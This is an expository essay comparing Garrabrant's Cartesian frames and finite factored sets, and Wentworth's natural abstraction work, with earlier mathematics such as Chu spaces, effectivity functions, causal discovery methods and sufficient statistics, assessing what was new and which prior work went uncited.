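Chu spaces are named after Po-Hsiung Chu, a student of the mathematician Michael Barr. Barr's 1979 book included Chu's general construction. In *Games semantics for linear logic*, Lafont and Streicher (1991) used the simplest case of this construction to interpret linear logic, in which assumptions can be used up. They called the structure a game and defined it as a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and an "evaluation bracket" that combines them. A Cartesian frame has the same three parts. According to the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, Lafont and Streicher understood the bracket's values as the payoffs of a two-person game of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind.

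Pratt's *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* (1995) also starts from Descartes and offers Chu spaces as a solution to the problem of how mind and body can affect each other. The columns of the table are physical events, the rows are states of a mind, and each entry shows whether the event has happened in that state. Pratt lets events interact only through states. One event comes before another if it has happened in every state where the other has happened.

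Suppose the possible states in making tea are "nothing has happened", "the kettle has boiled" and "the kettle has boiled and the tea is in the cup". Every state that includes the pouring also includes the boiling, so the boiling comes first. Similarly, a mind can pass from one state to another only if the new state includes every event in the old one. Pratt thus derived the order of events in time from the pattern of a table, which was one of Garrabrant's aims 25 years later.

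Pratt also asked whether a Chu space is better understood as a game or as a player. If Alice plays Bob, Bob's options look to Alice like tricks she has to guard against. Garrabrant makes much the same point about exchanging the rows and columns of a frame, which swaps an agent's choices with its uncertainty.

The idea of reading a Chu space as an interaction between a chooser and something outside it was therefore at least 25 years old. But Pratt wanted to explain causation, concurrent computing and quantum mechanics, and did not ask which events a player could ensure or observe. Garrabrant's claim to a new interpretation is fair if we compare it only with work on Chu spaces. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* links to Pratt's guide to that work and says that it and the next post mostly cover standard facts.

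### What a group can force

Researchers in other fields had studied what an agent can ensure, but without using Chu spaces. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced effectivity functions in 1982 to study voting and other ways of making collective choices. An effectivity function lists, for each group of people, the sets of outcomes that the group can guarantee. If a committee of three passes motions by majority vote, any two members can make a motion pass or make it fail, but one member alone can do neither.

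Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, built a formal logic for reasoning about such powers. The usual definition, which Kroupa and Teheux (2014) give in *Reasoning About Coalitional Effectivity in Modal Extension of Łukasiewicz Logic*, is that a group is effective for a set of outcomes *X* if

there is a joint strategy for the group such that, for every joint strategy of the others, the outcome is in *X*.

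This is Garrabrant's definition of ensuring, with the group as the agent and everyone else as the environment. The two committee members "control" the motion in Garrabrant's sense because they are effective both for passing and for failing.

Philosophers had a similar notion in the logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began developing in the 1980s. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini list it with Pauly's system among the main logics of what groups can achieve. In a basic version, an agent sees to it that something is true if the agent's choice guarantees it whatever everyone else does. A stricter version also requires that the result was not inevitable.

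Stit describes what an agent actually does, while ensuring describes what it could do, but stit can express ensuring as "it is possible that the agent sees to it". Control is stronger than either version of stit. For example, the umbrella carrier sees to it that there is "umbrella or sunshine", even in the strict sense, but does not control it.

### Recovering a game from its table

Garrabrant summarised much of the project as "trying to infer extensive-form games from normal-form games". The extensive form of a game is a tree that shows who moves when and what they know at the time. The normal form is a table of complete strategies and their results. A player who sees the weather before choosing simply has more rows in the table. Garrabrant wanted to know when one can recover facts about time and information from the table.

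Three economists had worked on this problem in the early 1990s. Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, observed that different trees can have the same table once duplicate strategies are removed, and studied what can still be learned from the table about a player's information. Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1994), in *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games*, studied "normal form information sets", where a player can decide as if knowing that the opponents' strategies lie in a certain subset. This requires that, for any two of the strategies under consideration, the player has a third that gives the same results as the first against that subset and as the second against everything else.

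This is very close to Garrabrant's definition of observing. By the argument about control, an observable event contains either all of a column or none of it. An agent therefore observes an event when it has a suitable third option for every pair of options and the corresponding set of columns. If the weather is the opponent, "carry an umbrella only if it rains" is the third strategy for the pair "always carry one" and "never carry one". The economists' version is more general in one way, because it also covers decisions among only some of a player's strategies. They also gave a condition for when a tree can represent all of these sets and an algorithm that finds such a tree whenever one exists.

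### Subagents and levels of description

Garrabrant's treatment of subagents has no such close match. One frame is a subagent of another if, for every environment *e* of the first, there is a morphism (*g*, *h*) from the first to the second and an environment *f* of the second with *h*(*f*) = *e*. Roughly, in any situation the smaller agent faces, its choice amounts to a choice by the larger agent.

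For one of two allies on the committee of three, the environment consists of her ally's vote and the third member's vote. If her ally votes yes, her vote determines whether the pair votes "yes, yes" or "no, yes", so she is a subagent of the pair. Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of subagent multiplicative, because the pair's options are combinations of its members' options. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. The driver who promises never to use the country road is an additive subagent of the driver who has made no promise.

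"Cartesian Frames" proves that combining two steps is enough to reach any subagent: restricting an agent's options and singling out one of its parts. For example, a company might give up some of its options, and its sales department might then choose among those that remain. Effectivity functions already describe how a group can do more than its members can separately, but only for a fixed list of players. Garrabrant's definition also relates an agent before a promise to the same agent after it, and it lets agents overlap.

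The framework can also redescribe a situation in less detail by replacing each world in the table with a coarser one and then merging identical rows and identical columns. If we describe the umbrella carrier's worlds only by their weather, the rows for carrying an umbrella and leaving it at home become identical. The agent then has effectively one option and can observe the rain, which it could not do before. Whether an agent observes something therefore depends on how finely we describe the world. Garrabrant and colleagues hope this will help with Leonard Savage's problem of how to know that the best act in a simplified decision problem would still be best in a more detailed one. They do not solve it, and they leave adding probabilities to future work.

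### How people have used the framework

Garrabrant hoped that a decent-sized group on the forums would come to use Cartesian frames as naturally as the standard picture of an agent exchanging actions and observations with its environment. This does not seem to have happened. Andrew Critch's 2022 posts on the boundaries of agents link to the introduction, and *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses frames to model worlds with several optimisers. By June 2021, when the AXRP podcast released the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, his main subject was finite factored sets, another way of deriving time from a set of possible worlds.

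Some readers valued the philosophy more than the mathematics. Ben Pace, reviewing the introduction on LessWrong, did not grasp the idea on the first few readings but later praised the post for measuring agency by "what facts about the world can I force to be true?" Researchers had used effectivity functions to measure the same thing since 1982.

### What was old and what was cited

The four tests give different results for different parts of the work. A Cartesian frame is the same mathematical object as a Chu space, but Garrabrant acknowledged this from the first post, so this part is not reinvention. But as with Tai's Model, the new name can make older results harder to find.

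Ensuring does fit the definition of reinvention, because it is the same notion as effectivity. Observing fits nearly as well, because it closely matches the economists' information sets. All of this work was in print by 1999, but neither the introduction nor the 2021 paper cites it. The paper cites Barr's book and links to a guide to Chu spaces, but it doesn't cite Pratt, Lafont and Streicher, or the stit logicians. The omission is more surprising in 2021 than in 2020, because the paper was meant for philosophers and was presented as a new way to think about acts.

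The main original contributions are the theory of subagents and the way the framework connects control and observation to the level of description. The theorem that control and observation exclude each other has a short proof but does not appear in the earlier work described here.

The missing references caused no known error, but they probably led to some unnecessary work. The economists' algorithm would have been a good starting point for recovering time and information from a table. Pauly had also characterised which lists of group powers can come from a game, a result that Goranko and colleagues later corrected for games with infinitely many outcomes. Starting from these results, Garrabrant could have spent less time on what a single agent can ensure and more on subagents.

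## Finite factored sets and the discovery of causes

Cartesian frames were partly an attempt to recover the order of events from a table of possible worlds. Garrabrant came to think that they mostly failed at this, and in May 2021 he announced a second attempt. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) describes a way to infer from statistics which facts come before others. Garrabrant credits Judea Pearl, from whom functional decision theory took its "do" operator, with showing that such inferences are possible. But other researchers had already extended Pearl's work in the same direction, and some had published methods that give the same answer on Garrabrant's main example.

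### How Pearl's method finds causes

Pearl's graphs have a dot for every variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the arrows cannot form a loop. In the example of the two colleagues, an arrow runs from snow to each colleague's lateness. A flat battery and an empty tank, by contrast, both have arrows into a car's failure to start. A variable with two arrows pointing into it, like this one, is called a collider.

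The rule for reading conditional independences off such a graph is d-separation. A path is any series of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. What we know blocks a path if

- the path passes through a known variable that is not a collider on it, or
- the path passes through a collider, and we know neither the collider nor anything it affects.

Two variables are d-separated when something blocks every path between them. One colleague's lateness is d-separated from the other's once we know whether it snowed. The battery and the tank are d-separated at first, but not once we know that the car won't start, because finding petrol in the tank then makes a flat battery more likely.

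By 1990 Pearl, Thomas Verma and Dan Geiger had proved that the rule is sound and complete. Soundness means that d-separated variables are conditionally independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph. Completeness means that if two variables are not d-separated, some distribution that fits the graph makes them dependent.

Causal discovery uses the rule in reverse. A researcher finds which variables are independent in the data, assumes that none of these independences is a coincidence, and looks for graphs that imply exactly those independences. The battery and the tank are independent of each other but both are related to the car's failure, so the arrows must point into the failure. If a researcher has only two variables, *X* and *Y*, and they are correlated, this method can't establish whether *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *X*, or something else causes both.

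### Where the variables come from

Garrabrant objects that this method starts from a list of variables already chosen. Someone may reason well from the wrong list, as a doctor might after misidentifying a symptom. Garrabrant would rather start with a set of possible worlds and their probabilities, and infer from these which variables are basic.

Suppose somebody sends a one-bit message *X*, which is 1 a quarter of the time. Interference *Z* flips the message one time in ten, whatever it is, and *Y* is the bit that arrives. So *Y* is the exclusive-or of *X* and *Z*, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. An observer who sees only *X* and *Y* would find these probabilities:

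| | *Y* = 0 | *Y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| *X* = 1 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

The observer wants to know which bit came first. *X* and *Y* are correlated, so Pearl's rules for two variables can't determine the order. But the table also contains *Z*, which is whether the two bits differ. The bits differ in 0.075/0.75 = 10 per cent of cases when *X* is 0 and 0.025/0.25 = 10 per cent when *X* is 1, so *X* and *Z* are independent. They differ in 0.025/0.7 = 3.6 per cent of cases when *Y* is 0 and 0.075/0.3 = 25 per cent when *Y* is 1, so *Y* and *Z* are dependent.

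If the observer thinks of adding *Z* to the list, the collider rule gives arrows from *X* and *Z* into *Y*. Pearl's method then gives the right answer, but it has no step for adding *Z*.

Adding every variable one can define doesn't work either. Let *W* be the pair (*X*, *Y*). Anyone who knows *W* knows the other three, so *X* and *Y* are independent given *W*, and so are *Y* and *Z*. Anyone who knows *Y* and *Z* can work out *X*, so *W* and *X* are independent given those two, and similar arguments apply to *W* and *Y* and to *W* and *Z*. Pearl's method connects two variables only if no set of other variables makes them independent. It would therefore draw no arrows, as if the four variables were unrelated.

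### Four ways to factor four worlds

Garrabrant represents a variable as a partition, which sorts the worlds into groups. We can think of a partition as a question and its groups as the possible answers. A factorisation of a set of worlds is a set of questions, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one world. The questions are its factors. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorisations.

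The table has four worlds, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is *X* and the second is *Y*. There are three ways to sort them into two pairs: by *X*, by *Y*, and by whether the digits differ, which is *Z*. Any two of these sortings together identify a world, which gives three factorisations. The fourth factorisation has a single factor, which puts each world in a group of its own.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that is enough to work it out. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, and strictly before if the other's history is also larger. The four factorisations give these histories:

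| Factors | History of *X* | History of *Y* | History of *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* and *Y* | *X* | *Y* | *X* and *Y* |
| *X* and *Z* | *X* | *X* and *Z* | *Z* |
| *Y* and *Z* | *Y* and *Z* | *Y* | *Z* |
| *W* | *W* | *W* | *W* |

Factors are independent sources of randomness, so orthogonal variables must be independent. *X* and *Y* are correlated, which rules out the first row, and *Y* and *Z* are correlated, which rules out the third. In the fourth row no two variables are orthogonal, so the independence of *X* and *Z* would be a coincidence. That leaves the second row, in which *X* comes strictly before *Y*.

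Worlds that look the same to the observer could also differ in hidden ways. Garrabrant therefore allows any larger factored set, with a function that maps each hidden world to an observable one. The conclusion still holds. Let *h*(*X*) be the history of *X*. Since *Y* and *Z* together determine *X*, every factor in *h*(*X*) is in *h*(*Y*) or *h*(*Z*). None is in *h*(*Z*), because *X* and *Z* are orthogonal, so all of *h*(*X*) lies in *h*(*Y*). By the same argument, all of *h*(*Z*) lies in *h*(*Y*). Since *Z* varies, *h*(*Z*) has at least one factor, which is not in *h*(*X*), so *Y* has a strictly larger history than *X*.

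Researchers can also use the method to identify which concepts are basic. Garrabrant adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the number and colour chosen independently. Someone could instead describe the symbol by its number and by whether it is "bleen", meaning a blue 0 or a green 1. Both descriptions identify the symbol, but researchers can usually infer from statistics that number and colour are the factors and that "bleen" comes after them.

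### The fundamental theorem

Conditional independence needs a further definition, because learning something can make factors depend on each other. Suppose *X* and *Z* are the factors and we learn that *Y* is 0. Two worlds remain, one in which *X* and *Z* are both 0 and one in which both are 1. If we take *X* from one world and *Z* from the other, we get a world where *Y* is 1, which we have ruled out.

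The history of a variable within a set of worlds *E* is the smallest set of factors *C* that meets two conditions. First, the factors in *C* must determine the variable within *E*. Second, if we take the values of the factors in *C* from one world in *E* and the values of all other factors from another world in *E*, the resulting world must also be in *E*. Once we know that *Y* is 0, the histories of *X* and *Z* each contain both factors, so *X* and *Z* are no longer orthogonal. The same happens to the battery and the tank once we know that the car won't start.

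Two variables *A* and *B* are orthogonal given a third variable *C* if their histories have no factor in common within the set of worlds for each value of *C*. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem is that this happens exactly when

P(*a*, *c*) · P(*b*, *c*) = P(*a*, *b*, *c*) · P(*c*)

for all values *a*, *b* and *c*, in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The equation is the usual definition of conditional independence. The theorem does for factored sets what soundness and completeness do for Pearl's graphs.

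The proof turns events into polynomials. The variables *x*₀ and *x*₁ stand for the two values of *X*, and *z*₀ and *z*₁ for those of *Z*. The event "*X* is 0" becomes *x*₀*z*₀ + *x*₀*z*₁, which factors into *x*₀(*z*₀ + *z*₁). The event "*Y* is 0" becomes *x*₀*z*₀ + *x*₁*z*₁, which doesn't factor, because the event requires *X* and *Z* to be equal. If the equation above holds for every suitable distribution, both sides must be the same polynomial. Polynomials factor in essentially only one way, so Garrabrant can use the factors to show that the histories don't overlap.

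The method can use conditional independence to order longer chains. Suppose somebody relays the received bit *Y* over a second noisy line, and it arrives as *R*. *R* depends on *X* and on *Z*, but is independent of each once we know *Y*. Garrabrant derives from this pattern that *X* comes before *Y* and *Y* before *R*. To show that the pattern is possible, he uses a model with an added factor whose three values set *R* to 0, set it to 1 or make it copy *Y*. The model therefore has twelve hidden worlds, which an observer can sort into only eight distinguishable ones.

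The theorem requires the set to be finite. With infinitely many coins, for example, whether all of them landed heads and whether all of them landed tails both depend on every coin, so the two questions should not be orthogonal. But however biased the coins are, at least one of the two events has probability zero, which makes the questions independent. Garrabrant also left open whether a computer can always decide if one variable must come before another, because nobody had shown how large a hidden set it would need to check.

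### Noise variables and deterministic variables

The factors already existed as the noise variables in structural causal models, a standard tool in Pearl's tradition. In these models, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise variable, and the noise variables are usually independent. Every variable therefore ultimately depends on the noise alone, and its history is normally its own noise together with the noise of all its ancestors in the graph. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained the connection in a comment on Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the forum post that announced the theory. He wrote that factored sets keep the independent noise variables but drop the assumption that a graph connects the observed ones.

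Researchers had also looked at variables that are exact functions of others. In 1990 Geiger, Verma and Pearl published a version of their rule for this case, called D-separation with a capital D. It treats a variable as known if everything that determines it is known. But it uses only the graph and a list of which variables are deterministic, not the functions themselves. In the message example, it would account for the fact that *X* and *Z* determine *Y*, but not the fact that *Y* and *Z* determine *X*. The second fact is a special property of exclusive-or and the key step in Garrabrant's inference.

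In the interview with Filan, AXRP's host, Garrabrant granted that parts of Pearl's work allow deterministic variables, but said they are much worse at inferring causes from data. He also described a more philosophical disagreement. Garrabrant sees a variable as nothing more than the information it carries, so if two variables always agree, asking which of them a third one depends on makes no sense.

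### A method that already gave the same answer

The closest match to Garrabrant's example comes from three researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, assume that an effect is some function of its cause plus independent noise:

*Y* = *f*(*X*) + *N*, with *N* independent of *X*.

They try to fit this equation in both directions. If it works only from *X* to *Y*, they infer that *X* causes *Y*. One version of the method applies to cyclic quantities, such as wind direction or the day of the week. On a circle with only two positions, 1 + 1 is 0, so addition is the same as exclusive-or.

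In the message example, taking *f*(*X*) = *X* leaves *Z* as the noise, which is independent of *X*. In the other direction, there are only four possible functions from *Y* to *X*. The two constant functions leave *X* or its opposite as the noise, and the other two leave *Z* or its opposite. All four depend on *Y*, so the equation doesn't fit in this direction, and the procedure infers that *X* causes *Y*.

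Six years later, Lee and Spekkens worked through this two-bit case in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015) and gave a test for it. Write *p*₀₁ for the probability that *X* is 0 and *Y* is 1, and so on. If *X* causes *Y* with noise of this kind, then *p*₀₀ · *p*₁₀ = *p*₁₁ · *p*₀₁. In the example, both sides are 0.016875. The corresponding test for *Y* causing *X* is *p*₀₀ · *p*₀₁ = *p*₁₁ · *p*₁₀, which fails because the left side is 0.050625 and the right side is 0.005625.

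Both methods have trouble when *X* is a fair coin, because *Y* then also equals 1 half of the time and both variables are independent of *Z*. Peters and colleagues had already identified this exception, and their procedure leaves the direction undecided because both directions are possible. Garrabrant's argument would put *X* strictly before *Y* and *Y* strictly before *X*, so no factored set fits the data. Garrabrant mentions a version of this problem, with four equally likely worlds, as a major obstacle to using the theory for mathematical statements.

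The two methods still differ in what they assume and conclude. Peters and colleagues' method requires someone to specify *X* and *Y* as the variables, while Garrabrant's uses only the four worlds and their probabilities, and identifies *X* and *Z* as basic.

Garrabrant's conclusion is also weaker, so it is less likely to be false. Lee and Spekkens prove that whenever one observed variable influences another, a model with only hidden common causes could have produced the same data. For example, a hidden bit might set *X* and also, with some noise, set *Y*. *X* would then not cause *Y*, but it would still come before *Y* in Garrabrant's sense, because *Y* would depend on the hidden bit, as *X* does, and also on the noise.

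Lee and Spekkens study all such cases at once by treating both observed bits as functions of independent hidden bits. This is a factored set model of the four worlds, under another name. They catalogue the probability tables that models with up to four hidden bits can produce. They also tried many models with five hidden bits and found no new kinds, which suggests that the list may be complete. Garrabrant's paper proposes, as future work, inferring time from the shape of the set of distributions a model can produce, even when no two variables are independent. Lee and Spekkens were already describing these shapes in 2015, but they didn't use them to define an order in time.

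### Witsenhausen's model of information

Hans Witsenhausen, an engineer at Bell Labs, came to similar mathematics in the 1970s from the study of control systems. He wanted to describe systems in which many agents act on partial information, without assuming that they act in a fixed order. He used a single product set, with one component for random events and one for each agent's action. An agent's information is, roughly, a partition of this set that groups together the points the agent can't tell apart. The order of the decisions follows from what each agent needs to know.

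In *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models*, Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) turned this into a theory of causes. They define the variables that precede *Y* as the smallest set that *Y*'s information depends on, apart from nature's choices. This set closely resembles one of Garrabrant's histories, but it contains other variables instead of independent factors. They also replace d-separation, which requires checking every path in a graph, with an equivalent test of whether two sets overlap.

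Their paper is dated 10 August 2021, eleven weeks after Garrabrant's announcement, so he could not have borrowed from it. Heymann and colleagues also have a different aim, which is to predict what happens when somebody intervenes in a system, including systems with causal loops that Pearl's usual graphs can't represent. They assume we already know the variables and what each can depend on. But Witsenhausen's work had been in print for over forty years, and it shows that one can derive an order in time from partitions of a product set.

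### Does "before" mean anything?

In the comments on the announcement, a reader asked what the inferred order has to do with causes. Suppose Alice looks into three envelopes, and Bob looks into ten, including Alice's three. Her knowledge depends on fewer envelopes, so it comes strictly before his in that order, even if Bob looked first and then told Alice what was in her three.

Christiano agreed that it was not quite right to call this relation causal, but answered that the contents of three envelopes do seem to lie upstream of the contents of ten. If Alice might misread a number, her knowledge also depends on her own error, so it no longer comes before Bob's. Garrabrant partly accepted the objection and said it was partly why he spoke of time rather than causality. The reader then asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that *X* is before *Y*. Garrabrant replied, "I don't have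 a great answer, which isn't a great sign."

He did offer one precise consequence, that *X* comes before *Y* exactly when everything orthogonal to *Y* is also orthogonal to *X*. So if *X* comes before *Y*, evidence that shares no factor with *Y* is no use for learning about *X* either. The fact is useful for reasoning about information, but this order may differ from the order in time. Garrabrant gives the example of a machine with two cells that keeps the first and replaces the second with the exclusive-or of both at every step. If it starts with *X* and *Z*, it holds *X* and *Y* after one step, and *X* and *Z* again after two. The second cell's value after two steps comes before its value after one in this order, because it is the original *Z*, from which *Y* was computed.

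This can help agents that predict themselves. When an agent chooses by forecasting the effects of its choice, the effects seem to come both before and after the choice. In Garrabrant's theory, a coarse description of something never comes after a more detailed one. A rough forecast of the effects can therefore come before the choice, and the full effects after it, without a loop.

The theory also gives a new definition of observing. An agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens, and if, given that the event doesn't happen, its choice is orthogonal to everything it cares about. The agent can then safely act as though the event has happened. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees tails fails the second condition, because its choice affects how much it would have won on heads. By this definition it hasn't observed tails, so it shouldn't simply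 act as though the coin landed tails. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent fails the first condition, because its choice affects whether the million is there.

### The missing sequence and the missing references

Garrabrant was surprised that nobody had recorded the number of factorisations of a set of each size in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work where mathematicians look up lists of numbers. He added the sequence on 30 April 2021 as A338681. A set with four elements has 4 factorisations, one with six has 61, one with eight has 1,681, and any set with a prime number of elements has only 1.

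This is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem. It suggests that few people had thought of counting factorisations, but mathematicians have long written sets as products. The count for a six-element set is also easy to derive. One factorisation has a single factor, and the other 6!/(2! × 3!) = 60 correspond to the ways to arrange six things in a grid of two rows and three columns, ignoring the order of the rows and columns.

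The theorem is better evidence of originality, because none of the earlier work described here covers conditional independence for arbitrary functions of independent factors without assuming a graph. In December 2024 Garrabrant and several co-authors published a revised theory of "factored space models". They renamed orthogonality "structural independence" and presented their main theorem as generalising the soundness and completeness of d-separation. They proposed the models as an alternative to causal graphs when some variables determine others, such as when a detailed description of something determines a coarser one.

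The 2021 paper does less to help a specialist relate it to existing research. After a few pages Garrabrant writes, "And here, we take our leave of Pearl." Half of the paper's ten references are to work by MIRI researchers or posts on LessWrong, and the only academic work on causal inference is Pearl's book from 2000. The work by Peters and colleagues was not hard to find by then. *A Subsampling-Based Method for Causal Discovery on Discrete Data* (2021) cites a version in a leading IEEE journal, along with several papers from 2017 and 2018 on the same problem.

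On the forum, people have explained and reformulated the theory more than they have applied it. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, wrote in a later review that he had thought about factored sets a good deal but still pictured the world with Pearl's diagrams. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Finite Factored Sets*, lists mostly older explanations near the top, though it also includes *Pythia*, a post from early 2026.

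### Finite factored sets on the four tests

The charge of reinvention is stronger for the example than for the theory. The factors are the noise variables of structural causal models, and Christiano's comment shows how close factored sets are to those models. Peters and colleagues had a method that infers the same order for *X* and *Y* from the same numbers, and Lee and Spekkens had studied the same kind of hidden model. All of this was available in 2021, and Garrabrant cited none of it except Pearl's book. He did add the definition of conditional orthogonality, the fundamental theorem, the idea of choosing the variables based on the data, and the definition of observing, which applies the mathematics to a problem that the statisticians were not working on.

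Missing the earlier work led to no known error in the theorems, but it made the example look more novel than it was. Peters and colleagues had already worked out many of the cases in which both directions fit, so Garrabrant could have used their results to say more about when his inference fails. Lee and Spekkens's catalogue would have been a natural starting point for his question about how many hidden worlds one needs to consider. The paper may also have lost readers who work on causal discovery, since they would have had to make these comparisons themselves.

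## Natural abstractions and older theories of what a summary keeps

Factored space models can include both a coarse and a detailed description of the same thing, but they don't determine which coarse descriptions are worth having. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has worked on that question since about 2020. A turning gear has too many atoms for anyone to track, yet people understand it well enough from a few facts, such as its speed and temperature. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of minds, including AI systems, will arrive at much the same compact summaries, which he calls natural abstractions.

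In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth starts by observing that abstraction usually means summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. He adds that science could hardly work as it does unless such summaries were often small. If the hypothesis is right, people could find familiar concepts inside an AI and use them to specify what it should do.

The natural abstraction hypothesis has two parts. The universality hypothesis is that most minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions consist of information found in many places in the world. For example, any small patch of a gear is enough to work out how fast the gear is turning, but the exact velocity of one of its atoms is recorded almost nowhere except in that atom.

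### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's first main result takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃ and so on be the successive messages, each of which depends only on the one before. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain. By the telephone theorem, the difference between

P(*M*₁ | *M*ₙ) and P(*M*₁ | *M*ₙ₊₁)

shrinks to nothing as *n* grows. Far enough down the line, each player can infer almost exactly the same things about the original message as the next player can.

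The proof uses mutual information, written I(*A*; *B*), which is the number of bits that learning *B* tells you about *A* on average. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so I(*M*₁; *M*ₙ) never rises. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. For any small number *ε*, there is therefore a point in the line after which, for every *k*,

I(*M*₁; *M*ₙ) − I(*M*₁; *M*ₙ₊ₖ) = I(*M*₁; *M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₊ₖ) < *ε*.

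The middle term is how much *M*ₙ tells someone about *M*₁ if they already know the later message. Since this is almost nothing, the two messages support almost the same beliefs about *M*₁.

Suppose each message consists of a colour and a bit. Every player copies the colour perfectly but gets the bit wrong one time in ten. After ten handovers the bit matches the original only 55 per cent of the time, and eventually it is no better than a guess, leaving the colour as the only information about the original message.

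Wentworth sometimes overstated the theorem, summarising it as showing that information is either lost or carried by quantities that stay exactly equal. If the first player gets the bit wrong one time in ten, the second one time in a hundred, the third one time in a thousand, and so on, the bit is right about 89 per cent of the time however long the line, although every handover makes it slightly less reliable. Wentworth discussed such cases in the original post but left them out of a later summary. He also cited the theorem as evidence that distant things interact through small summaries, but it puts no limit on the size of the summaries, since players who copied perfectly would pass on everything.

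The result could have been derived easily from existing mathematics. The beliefs P(*M*₁ | *M*ₙ) form a martingale when read from the far end of the line towards the start, which means that the expected next value is always the present value. Joseph Doob's convergence theorem, in print by 1953, guarantees that they converge.

### What to keep of a thousand coin flips

The belief P(*M*₁ | *M*ₙ) is also a standard object in statistics. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher introduced the sufficient statistic, a summary of data that keeps everything the data say about a chosen quantity. Suppose you flip a coin 1,000 times without knowing *p*, its chance of landing heads. A particular sequence with *k* heads has the probability

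*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

which depends on the sequence only through *k*. You can therefore forget the order and estimate *p* from the number of heads, which has 1,001 possible values where the sequence has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic, because you could work it out from any other sufficient statistic. In the telephone theorem, P(*M*₁ | *M*ₙ) is a minimal sufficient statistic of the *n*th message for the original one.

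The number of heads remains a single number however often you flip the coin. In 1935 and 1936 Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and E. J. G. Pitman independently showed how unusual this is. They studied repeated, independent measurements of a continuous quantity whose possible values do not depend on the unknown *θ*. Under some conditions of smoothness, a sufficient statistic can stay the same size as measurements accumulate only if each measurement *x* has a distribution of the form

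P(*x* | *θ*) = *b*(*x*) · exp(*U*(*θ*) · *g*(*x*)) / *Z*(*θ*).

Statisticians call this an exponential family. A coin flip has this form if *x* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, *g*(*x*) is *x*, and *U* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of heads. Adding up *g*(*x*) over all the flips gives the number of heads.

Wentworth extended the theorem to measurements that depend on one another, as long as each depends directly on only a few others. If a short summary exists, all but a few terms of the distribution must take the exponential form. He called this the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which made its origin clear. He also hoped to prove that natural abstractions lead to distributions of this form, but the proof turned out to be wrong. He later gave an 80 per cent chance that the statement itself was false.

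A summary may also be worth having if it keeps only some of the relevant information. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, which compresses data *X* into a summary *T* that helps to predict a target *Y*. It chooses *T* to minimise

I(*X*; *T*) − *β* · I(*T*; *Y*),

where *β* sets how much a bit of information about the target is worth. Let *X* be the first 1,000 flips of the coin and *Y* the next 1,000. If *β* is 1 or less, the best summary is to keep nothing, because *T* can never tell you more about *Y* than about *X*. Larger values make it worth distinguishing a few ranges for the number of heads, and in the limit *T* keeps the exact number.

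Wentworth wanted a summary that would serve many purposes, whereas the information bottleneck requires someone to choose a target *Y* and a trade-off parameter *β*. But he proposed keeping the information that is relevant far away, which amounts to choosing distant things as the target, so the two approaches have much in common.

### What redrawing cannot erase

The telephone theorem applies only to variables arranged in a chain, but Wentworth's next definition works for any collection of variables. You pick a variable at random, redraw its value from its probability distribution given all the others, and repeat this many times. Any information about the starting values that survives is redundant. If ten clocks always agree, for example, the time survives because the other nine determine the value of whichever clock you redraw. If the variables are independent dice, no information about the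 starting rolls remains once you have redrawn every die.

This procedure is essentially Gibbs sampling, which Stuart and Donald Geman introduced in 1984 for restoring damaged images. Statisticians use it to sample from complicated distributions, so they want the effect of the starting values to disappear quickly. Wentworth, who pointed out the connection himself, was interested in whatever information about the starting values is never lost.

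The coin shows a difficulty with his definition. If you initially consider every bias equally likely, and *k* of the other 999 flips are heads, the redrawn flip lands heads with probability (*k* + 1)/1001. Each redraw changes the number of heads by at most one, so the number drifts slowly. If you start with 700 heads, the expected number falls to 600 after about 347,000 redraws and to 550 after another 347,000. Information about the bias is therefore eventually lost from a thousand flips, and would last forever only in an infinite sequence.

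In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer, the cognitive scientist who studied gliders, proposed a different measure of redundancy, meaning the information that several variables share about a target. Other researchers later proved that no such measure could have all the desired properties. Wentworth did not consider this work useful for his purposes, because it concerns small systems and he expected a good definition to exist only for large ones.

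### Chairs, cholesterol and kinds

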